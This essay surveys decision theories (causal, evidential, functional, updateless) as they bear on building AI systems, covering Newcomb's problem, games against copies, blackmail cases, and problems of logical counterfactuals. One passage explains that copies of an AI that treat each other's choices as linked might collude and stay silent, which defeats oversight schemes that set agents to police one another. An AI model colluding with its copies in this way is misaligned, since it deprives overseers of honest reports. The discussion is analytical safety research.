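# Leaving an AI's Decision Theory to the AI: Indirect Specification and the Trust It Requires

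## What is a decision theory, and why would one have to be chosen for an AI?

A decision theory is a rule that ranks the actions open to an agent, given what the agent believes and wants. For most choices, from buying insurance to crossing a road, the rules that philosophers and economists defend give the same ranking, so it doesn't matter which is right. They give different rankings when a choice is evidence about something it does not cause, such as when someone has already predicted the choice or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice in another room. People seldom meet such cases, but an AI system may meet them often, because its owner can copy the program or run it in advance. Its developers therefore have a reason to care which rule it follows, but specialists disagree about which rule is correct.

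### Expected utility

The theories share most of their concepts. An agent's *probabilities* measure how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, that something is or will be true. Its *utilities* are numbers that represent how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility.

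The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but having something to carry, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and the walker gets wet, and 10 if it stays dry and the walker is unburdened. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the same three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8, leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

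Taking an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, but actions often do change the probabilities involved, and an agent that ignores this makes mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He mistakenly treats the result as settled, when studying makes him more likely to pass.

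So the weights have to be probabilities *given the action*, and that phrase has two readings. An action can change the probability of an outcome by helping to cause it. It can also change the probability by being evidence about the outcome. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. The two readings usually give the same probability, but decision theorists have spent half a century studying the cases where they differ.

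### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these cases, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined the agent and guessed its choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The contents of the boxes are fixed by the time the agent chooses.

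Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines accuracy given the choice, so the predictor correctly predicts 90 percent of the people who take one box and 90 percent of those who take two. Neal uses this definition because overall accuracy can be high without any skill. If nine people in ten take both boxes, a predictor that always guesses "both" is right 90 percent of the time.

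*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks actions by E[U | a], the expected utility conditional on the agent's taking action a. In words, the best action is the one that would be the best news. With money standing in for utility:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks actions by E[U | do(a)], the expected utility if something sets the action to a. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Since the choice has no effect on the contents, x is the same whichever action the agent considers:

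- One box: x × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 = x × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes come out exactly $1,000 ahead, whatever x is and whatever the prediction was.

The notation do(a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models, means setting an action from outside the model rather than observing that the agent took it. Someone who sees a barometer's needle drop should expect rain, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the weather. Conditioning on a treats the agent's choice like the observed drop, as evidence about what kind of agent it is and therefore about what the predictor guessed. The do operator removes that inference and keeps only the effects of the action.

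MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, also describe how one would measure each quantity. To measure the evidential quantity, one need only watch similar agents choose and record what they win. Most one-boxers would win $1 million. To measure the causal quantity, an experimenter would have to assign the choices at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. The million would then turn up equally often in both groups, and the two-boxers would average $1,000 more. CDT and EDT agree about both sets of data but disagree about which should guide a choice.

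Nor does the conflict need an uncanny predictor. With these prizes, EDT ranks one box higher as soon as the accuracy passes 50.05 percent.

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that each of those rich people would have been $1,000 richer if they had taken both. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) presents their reply as the claim that the predictor is bribing people with a fortune to give up being rational, much as an eccentric might pay people to believe that the sky is green. Neither side has found an argument that the other must accept, and each theory has implications in some cases that its own defenders find awkward.

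### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

A second case replaces the predictor with a twin. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a version in which the other player reasons exactly as the agent does, and both know it. The table shows what the agent receives.

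| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows CDT reasons that its choice can't influence the copy's and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so it defects. The copy does the same, and each gets $1,000. An agent that follows EDT treats its own choice as near-certain evidence of the copy's. It compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates.

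As the philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979, this is Newcomb's problem with new labels. The figures in the table stay the same if the left column is relabeled "predictor expected one box" and the right column "predictor expected two boxes". If the other player is a near-copy that matches the agent's choice nine times in ten, EDT again gives expected payoffs of $900,000 and $101,000.

Some theorists want the agent to cooperate here without treating its choice merely as evidence, so they change what it evaluates. *Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed from the earlier timeless decision theory, ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure, wherever that procedure is computed. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who supposes that one gives a certain answer to 6288 +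 1048 would suppose that the other gives it too. An FDT agent facing its copy considers what would follow if their shared procedure returned "cooperate", in which case the copy would cooperate too. It treats the predictor's model of it the same way, and takes one box. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, ranks whole policies, meaning plans for what to do under each possible observation, by how good they looked before any observation came in. The difference shows when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts the million in the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. EDT and CDT agents see the million and take both boxes. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have wanted the predictor to find, and leaves the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues also class FDT as updateless, because they read it as choosing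 a policy without conditioning on what the agent has seen.

### Why software meets such cases

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has called a version of Newcomb's problem with a 90 percent accurate predictor a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal thinks a predictor could use present technology to sort people into groups, find out how each group tends to choose, and reach an accuracy at which the two theories conflict. But Neal argues that accuracy near 100 percent would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts, which needs brain measurements far beyond anything now possible, and that quantum physics rules out a perfect duplicate of the brain's state in any case.

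These obstacles concern brains, whereas a program's complete state is a file. Someone who has the file and knows the input can run the program beforehand to see what it does, or run it many times if its output is partly random. They can also start a thousand instances of it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, observes that successful software normally has many copies, and that both Newcomb's problem and the dilemma against a replica are easy to set up for agents whose source code can be copied. He adds that, as of 2019, copies of existing systems interacted, if at all, only in rigid ways that programmers had specified in advance.

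That qualification is now dated. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents built on language models now interact in markets, bidding and social networks. It is already common for both sides to run on the same model family, if not the same system, partly because users all want one of the few most capable models. Exact duplicates remain rare, since they would need the same prompts and surrounding software as well as the same model, so two such agents are usually similar but not identical.

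Decision theory also makes a difference to what current models do. Kundu and colleagues put nine language models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When the prompt left similarity out, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. In its written reasoning, it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker beyond its control, which is the causal view. The evidence is limited because each setting had only ten samples and the similarity score was just a number in the prompt. The experiment measures how models respond when told that they are alike, and gives little evidence about how two models that really are related would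 play.

Cooperation between copies of an AI may not be good for the people in charge. MacDermott and colleagues note that several proposals for keeping powerful AI systems honest rely on setting agents to police one another, in the hope that each will find it worthwhile to expose the rest. These proposals depend on the agents defecting against each other, but agents that treat a copy's choice as tied to their own might all stay silent instead.

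If the predictor works by simulating the agent, however, the agent cannot tell while deliberating whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the million to be there. Neal concludes that CDT therefore ranks one box first, because a possible gain of $1,000,000 for the original outweighs a possible loss of $1,000. The argument depends on the assumptions that a detailed simulation of a mind is conscious and that the simulated agent cares about the money its original receives. If both assumptions hold, the two theories agree. A copyable agent's choice therefore depends on whether it believes it could be a simulation, as well as on its decision theory.

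### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Which decision theory should an AI have?" can mean at least three things: which theory correctly describes how a rational agent chooses, which theory people would want an AI to follow, or how a particular design comes to follow one theory or another. Oesterheld separates the third question, an engineering problem, from the question of which theory to want, and adds in a footnote that the theory we want an AI to follow may differ from the correct one.

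This is easiest to see if we assume that CDT is correct. Its defenders can grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the moment arrives. A person would find this difficult, but an engineer can build the disposition into a machine. Suppose an engineer accepts CDT and expects a predictor that is 90 percent accurate to examine her machine after it leaves the workshop. Her design then causally affects the prediction. Using CDT, she calculates that a machine that takes one box will earn $900,000 on average and a machine that takes both will earn $101,000. She therefore builds the machine that takes one box, even though she believes it will choose wrongly every time. More generally, neither CDT nor EDT is *self-recommending*,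 meaning that a follower of either would, given the chance, replace it with something slightly different.

The builder may also want something other than what is rational from the AI's point of view. For example, she could believe that cooperating with one's copies is correct and still prefer that the AI systems she has set to watch each other not cooperate.

Answering the other two questions would still leave the question of how to make an AI follow the chosen theory. A language model's dispositions come from training, not from a formula for expected utility that developers write into it. Oesterheld left open which decision theory, if any, describes systems that learn from rewards, and showed that when an overseer scores an AI's actions, the scoring method can matter as much as the AI's own way of choosing. The nine models in the similarity experiment differ in how they treat a near-copy,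 but probably not because anyone picked a decision theory for each.

To give a machine a sound way of deciding, it seems that its builders must first know which decision theory is sound, and understand it well enough to recognise it in what they have built. They do not know which theory is sound. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem without a consensus. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a 2020 survey that put 100 philosophical questions to around 2,000 philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 of them answered the question about Newcomb's problem: 39 percent accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31 percent towards one, and 31 percent gave some other reply (a respondent could endorse more than one). Specialists in decision theory lean much more heavily towards two boxes, though a minority disagree. Even if they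 all agreed about what is rational, the question of what to build would remain open.

AI systems already in use will treat their copies and predictors in one way or another, even if people have not agreed on a decision theory. The alternative to stating the answer directly is *indirect specification*, in which people name a process that would yield it, such as their own reflection under better conditions or the AI's own reasoning. They would then have to rely on that process, because they do not know how to check its answer.

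## Is any existing decision theory good enough to build into an AI?

Builders who cannot tell which decision theory is correct might settle for one that is good enough. Engineers design bridges with Newtonian mechanics even though it is strictly false, because its errors are too small to matter. A good enough decision theory for an AI would have to meet three requirements. First, agents that follow it should choose acceptably in the situations they will face. Second, its formula should have a definite value even when the agent is a program running inside the world it reasons about. Third, it should still work when that world is too large for the agent to list everything that might happen. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first requirement, but researchers who want to build agents have had at least as much trouble with the other two.

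### CDT against a predictor

An agent that follows CDT usually gets only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and it defects against its own copy. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) add a case in which someone exploits the agent. A researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a threat. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the program at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and it never activates if the program sends her $100 million in that time. Since a crash would hurt her too, she will release the virus only if she is sure the program will pay. A CDT program that finds the virus already released will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus.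 A program that would refuse to pay keeps its money, because she never threatens it.

An AI can face a Newcomb-like problem even if the predictor is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI's own programmers, who know its inner workings, might predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

These losses strengthen the argument that one-boxers end up rich, known as the "Why aren't you rich?" argument. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and also that the two groups never had the same opportunities. The predictor gave one-boxers a full box and two-boxers an empty one, and they think each person should make the most of what is already there.

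Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. They accept that a rigged problem can make any rule look good. If a predictor rewarded people who always pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, "alphabetical decision theory" would make them rich. That problem is rigged because the predictor pays people for how they decide rather than for what they choose.

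The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He defends CDT, and he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He argues that a causal decision theorist will not call the problem fair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent doesn't control. He adds that which choice does better depends on the comparison. Among people who face the same boxes, those who take both always leave with $1,000 more, but one-boxers do better over their whole lives because they face better boxes. Sjölander (2026) objects more generally in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

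A builder can choose how to count more easily. Schwarz says an engineer picking a decision rule for an agent would compare whole lives. He doesn't think this comparison settles what is rational, and he notes that no rule is safe everywhere, since someone might set out to punish the followers of any given rule. But an engineer who expects her machine to meet predictors more often than such people still has a reason not to give it CDT. The causalist answer is therefore a weak defence of CDT as a design, even though it is a respectable defence of CDT as an account of rationality.

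### Death in Damascus

Some predictors leave a CDT agent unable to settle on a choice. In a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he survives only if Death goes to the other city. Death chose a city yesterday, based on a perfect prediction of where the man would go. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, suppose that the man values his life at $1,000 and that fleeing costs $1.

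Let p be the man's probability that Death will be in Damascus. Neither choice affects where Death goes, so CDT gives:

- Stay: (1 − p) × $1,000
- Flee: p × $1,000 − $1

If the man is 90 percent sure that he will stay, he is also 90 percent sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as he leans towards fleeing, he gains evidence that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. James Joyce, a prominent causal decision theorist, holds that a rational agent keeps revising in this way until the options are equally good, which happens when the man is 50.05 percent sure that he will stay. Soares and Levinstein assume that he then decides by flipping a mental coin with that bias. Death can foresee how the coin will land, so the man dies in either city, and just under half the time he has also paid a dollar for the journey. The Machine Intelligence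 Research Institute's announcement of this work, *New paper* (2017), comments that a CDT agent would give up any amount of utility in such a pointless flight.

Arif Ahmed devised a variant in which the man could save himself. Fleeing is now free, and a merchant offers, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. The man will certainly die if he doesn't buy it. Buying it and letting it decide gives him an even chance of living, which is worth $499 after the price of the coin. CDT nevertheless rejects the coin, because the causal values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so one of them is always at least $500.

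The same problem could arise in computer security. Suppose a program can guard one of two servers, and an attacker has run a copy of the program to learn which one it will leave unguarded. The program should pay a little for a hardware source of random numbers that the attacker's copy doesn't share. But a CDT program won't pay if the attacker has already committed to a target.

Not all causal decision theorists accept that their theory has this result. Joyce allows the man to do anything once his options are equally good, and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT then determines only what the man should believe. Soares and Levinstein therefore built a case that any standard version of CDT must address. In this case, the man can also climb Mount Olympus. The climb is worth $500 to him if Death meets him there, because he gets to talk with the gods, and −$1 if Death does not. Wherever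 Death is, either city has a higher payoff than Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. The man goes to a city and dies with nothing, when he could have had $500. Schwarz is not persuaded by such examples and knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong.

### The smoking lesion and the blackmail letter

EDT agents handle Death easily by buying the coin and climbing the mountain. They have trouble when an action is evidence of an outcome it does not affect. The classic example is an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion gives people a love of smoking and also gives 99 percent of them a fatal cancer, which only 1 percent of other people get. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. CDT ranks smoking higher, because it adds $1,000 whether or not the agent has the lesion. EDT treats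 smoking as evidence of the lesion. The lesion raises the chance of cancer by 98 percentage points, an expected loss of $980,000, so EDT ranks abstaining higher if smoking raises the agent's probability of having the lesion by just over a tenth of a percentage point or more.

In Yudkowsky's harsher version, the act that looks like bad news is good for the agent. A gene makes people chew gum and makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, which gum helps to prevent. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8 percent of chewers and 11 percent of non-chewers die. An EDT agent that takes chewing as strong evidence of the gene avoids gum and so raises its risk of death.

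The philosopher Ellery Eells gave the standard defence of EDT. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to smoke. An agent that has noticed the craving, or "tickle", already has this evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette gives it no more. EDT then permits smoking. Schwarz adds that Ahmed and another defender of EDT, Huw Price, have argued convincingly that a medical case would have to be very unusual to escape this defence. However, proponents of the defence think that it also leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the agent would give up the million that made EDT attractive. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) reports that critics thought the early attempts to reconcile the two theories in this way had failed, but credits the philosopher Simon Huttegger with a newer model of deliberation that does reconcile them.

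An agent cannot use self-knowledge to escape XOR blackmail in the same way ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two"). A homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

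An EDT agent pays, because it reasons that if it pays, it has no termites and loses $1,000, and that if it refuses, it has termites and loses $1,000,000. But paying doesn't affect whether it has termites. Homeowners who would pay have termites exactly as often as homeowners who would refuse, and differ only in when they get the letter. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the letter links the termites to the payment itself, not to a desire the agent could notice beforehand.

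The cost can be large. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the target is a trading program with a 0.4 percent chance of losing $150 million in a corporate scandal, and the letter's sender demands $100 million. A program that would refuse to pay loses an average of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million to scandals. A program that would pay loses the same amount to scandals, plus an average of $99.6 million because it gets the letter and pays in the other 99.6 percent of cases.

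Soares and Levinstein consider this fatal to EDT. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree that EDT is flawed but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because other theories, including FDT, give the same verdict there. So a builder can want an AI that takes one box without having to accept one that pays for good news.

### Objections to FDT

An FDT agent takes one box, smokes, ignores the letter and climbs the mountain. Yudkowsky and Soares explain these choices by the source of each correlation. The predictor contains a model of the agent's decision procedure, so its prediction would differ if the procedure's output did. The lesion contains no such model. Yudkowsky offers a test that even a causal decision theorist can apply. A CDT agent would want to commit in advance to taking one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill that box,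 but it would see no point in committing to avoid gum, because that would not change its genes.

Schwarz thinks that FDT's advice is sometimes absurd. Suppose a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin a man if it came out. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and nothing like this will ever happen again. On Schwarz's reading, FDT recommends that the man refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. But he is already being blackmailed, and refusing now cannot change that.

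Suppose that ruin would cost the man $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a few who would not. A policy of paying costs $1, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that a refuser is targeted. An agent that picks the better policy in advance will therefore refuse only if that chance is below one in a million. A reader who replied to Schwarz made the same point without the numbers, arguing that FDT agents do better overall because the situations in which they lose are so unlikely. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks it is fairer to test how an agent does in each decision it faces, however it came to face it, but admits that he can't prove this. Another reader suggested that the man can't assume he is real, because he might be the blackmailer's mental model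 of him. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz's other example is harder to set aside. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not at all. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. A reader objected that the story would need an infinite chain of ancestors if every one of them had reasoned this way. Schwarz replied that he never meant the match between father and son to be certain, and that he sees no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The refuser in the blackmail case can at least point to the threats he never received, whereas this man accepts a worse life for the sake of something that has already happened.

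Schwarz also suggests getting FDT's attractive results by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. Under CDT, a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent, and a proud man who would rather bring his blackmailer down with him will refuse to pay. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That may be true for people, but someone who has an AI's code can set up such a situation in an afternoon.

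### An action that the program will not take

Each theory evaluates actions using a conditional. Under EDT, an agent considers what to expect if it takes an action; under CDT, what would happen if something set the action; and under FDT, what would follow if its decision procedure returned the action. But a deterministic program returns only one action. If it knows its own code well enough to work out which one, it knows that the "if" condition is false for every other action.

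For EDT, the trouble is division by zero. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action, which is 0/0 if the program is certain not to take the action. Schwarz objects that many authors, from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov onwards, have argued that probabilities can be well defined even in such cases. But a well-defined probability can still lead to a bad decision. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine a program that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Its estimate of what would follow from going right is therefore an estimate for a damaged machine, so it keeps going left, however good the right-hand path may be.

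CDT avoids this by cutting the action off from its causes, but someone must first draw a causal diagram in which the action is a single node. A real machine's action comes from a great many transistors. Soares and Fallenstein consider a case where some choices take more computation than others and might overheat the machine. A diagram with a single node for the action leaves out the heat, but if the diagram includes every transistor, it isn't obvious where to cut.

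#### The five-and-ten problem

A sharper version of the difficulty needs a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. In plain words, if a system can prove that *a proof of some statement would make that statement true*, then it can prove the statement. In symbols, with □ for "the system can prove":

□(□P → P) → □P

The theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove "If I can prove it, it's true" for every statement, because it could then prove everything, including falsehoods. This is surprising because the principle sounds like ordinary confidence in one's own reasoning.

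Suppose a program can pick up either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get the most money. It is given its own code and the code of its small world, which pays out whatever it picks up. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds a proof of one where x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, this program always takes the 5. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0".

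1. Suppose that P has a proof. With enough time, the program finds it.
2. Since 5 is larger than 0, the program takes the 5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the 10. In standard logic an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program can follow steps 1 to 4 itself, so it can prove this.
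6. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
7. It finds the proof and takes the 5.

Every step of the reasoning is valid. The program takes the 5 because it has proved that the 10 is worthless, and the proof holds only because the program takes the 5. Searching longer leads to a worse choice here, since a program that stopped early would have taken the 10.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that they skewed this example by making the 10 the default. A program that looks for the shortest proof about both bills and acts on it would take the 10 here. But if its world is harder to predict, the shortest proof can again be spurious. A little uncertainty doesn't help either, because a program that is 95 percent sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does.

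Forcing the program to try each action now and then, at moments it can't foresee, often helps, because it then learns from experience what the 10 is worth. But the program can also learn the wrong lesson from these trials. If it applies for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code, for example, an occasional random theft might go unpunished as a one-off, so the program would learn that stealing is worthwhile. If it then adopted a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see this in the code and reject it.

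#### What a theory of logical counterfactuals must supply

FDT and UDT depend most heavily on a solution, because they require working out what would follow if a mathematical function had an output it does not have. This is called a *logical counterfactual*. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so if the function in fact returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" implies that the opaque box is empty, that it is full and, in Schwarz's example, that it contains a round square.

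A theory would first have to specify which other facts change along with the output. An exact copy of the agent must change too, and presumably so must a copy in another programming language, an opponent that mirrors the agent 80 percent of the time, and a person with a rough idea of how the agent thinks. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to find all of these in a detailed description of the world, let alone to determine how much each should change. The theory would also have to specify which laws of logic to suspend, so that the supposition doesn't imply everything, and how to assign probabilities afterwards. Schwarz doubts that these would still be probabilities in the usual sense. He also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gave a different answer to one problem should hold fixed FDT's answers to all others. If not, the agent might choose an act because of benefits that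 come from a different act in a different problem.

The closest thing to a formal definition is a version of UDT that searches for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy for which it can prove "if the agent follows this policy, this outcome results". Soares and Fallenstein show that this method can fail when it evaluates a program that always returns "Low". Because the program provably never returns "Medium", the sentence "if it returns Medium, the best outcome results" is provable, so the method can pick "Medium" as best even when "High" would lead to a better outcome. The method avoids this problem when it evaluates its own choice. If it could prove that it would not choose a policy, it would choose that policy, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. But the method requires determining which statements have proofs, which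 no ordinary computer can always do, and it cannot handle chance.

A better predictor can also do worse under this method. Two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets their own number in dollars if the two numbers total no more than 10. A human who has heard that UDT predicts well writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9.

These papers claim less than their examples might suggest. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that neither CDT nor EDT defines the best available action, and that UDT is promising but unfinished. They allow that questions about impossible outputs may turn out to be meaningless. Soares and Levinstein concede that FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between programs, and that neither exists in full. Demski and Garrabrant's point is that people easily choose the larger bill, but nobody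 can yet write down how they do it. The two say they aren't worried about real machines working out their own actions in advance. Schwarz thinks FDT's own formulation creates the problem, because the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is an ordinary possibility and contradicts no mathematics.

### Worlds too large to list

Leonard Savage, the statistician who extended expected utility theory to an agent's own subjective probabilities, thought the theory suited only what he called "small worlds", where an agent can think through every consequence in advance. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, recounts Savage's explanation that an agent in a small world can always look before it leaps, while an agent in a large world can't cross some bridges until it comes to them. Naudé infers that a machine that maximises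 expected utility must stay in narrow applications, and that worries about its goals are therefore somewhat less urgent. His examples of narrow applications, in March 2023, were chatbots and search engines. Language models now also run agents that trade and bid against one another, so builders can't rely on narrow applications to keep an AI safe. This doesn't show that Savage was wrong, because these agents may not be maximising expected utility at all.

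Demski and Garrabrant make the objection more precise. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of ways the world might be, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees assume that the true world is on the list. But an agent is smaller than the world it lives in, and it can't hold a complete model of that world, because the model would have to include a complete model of the agent itself. If the true world is not on the list, the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates can be arbitrarily bad.

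One guarantee about prediction holds even if the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. If a hypothesis starts with probability π, the agent's total error, measured on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that hypothesis's error by at most log(1/π). For a hypothesis that starts at one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits, no matter how long the agent keeps predicting. So the agent predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis. Results about good actions still require the true world to be among the hypotheses. This is a bigger problem for UDT than for its rivals, because UDT has the agent do whatever its earlier self would have planned, and the earlier self may never have imagined the situation.

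One response is to stop averaging over the possibilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that can hold several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It works out what each action would yield under the hypothesis least favourable to that action, then takes the action with the highest such yield. Suppose one action yields 10 under one hypothesis and −50 under another, while a second action yields 2 under both. A Bayesian agent that is 95 percent confident in the first hypothesis takes the first action, because its expected yield is 7, while the worst-case agent takes the second, because it yields at least 2.

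In Aryal and colleagues' tests, this agent had a smaller worst-case shortfall from the best possible result than standard learning agents did. It also found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. The program is a proof of concept that handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. An agent that always prepares for the worst also passes up many likely gains, and someone must still decide which hypotheses are bad enough to guard against and plausible enough to include.

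### What specialists think, and what a builder should fear

Specialists disagree about whether the theories have failed. Schwarz denies that most decision theorists regard both CDT and EDT as faulty, and he suspects that Ahmed sees no case in which EDT goes wrong. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, neither answer to Newcomb's problem won a majority, though decision theorists leaned clearly towards taking two boxes. FDT has gained some standing since the journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defended it in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Sjölander, writing in June 2026, still finds no consensus after decades of debate. He proposes another candidate, "personal decision theory", which he shows to be optimal by his own measure under certain assumptions. These disputes are mostly about what it is rational to do rather than what to build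 into an AI.

For a builder, the failures that matter most are those that somebody can cause on purpose. Anyone who has a CDT agent's code can threaten it, hide from it or wait for it, and can repeat the trick on every copy. EDT's weakness for the blackmail letter can also be exploited, but the blackmailer needs a reputation for honesty and must know something that the agent does not. The smoking lesion has been useful to philosophers, but few machines are likely to face it, because it requires a hidden cause that shapes the agent's choice without leaving any trace that the agent can detect. The case of the father who followed FDT is also mainly of philosophical interest, at least until AI systems have reason to believe that they owe their existence to how an ancestor made the same choice.

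The missing definitions matter to people who want to check an AI's decisions against a standard before they rely on it, though nobody expects a deployed system to turn down $10 because of Löb's theorem. Soares and Fallenstein argue that tests alone can't provide this assurance, and cite an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm ran on real hardware and turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers, which a simulated board would never have revealed. The example makes a good case for understanding a system as well as testing it, but it doesn't show that this requires a complete decision theory. It is a further question whether people must have one before they leave the choice of decision theory to the AI.

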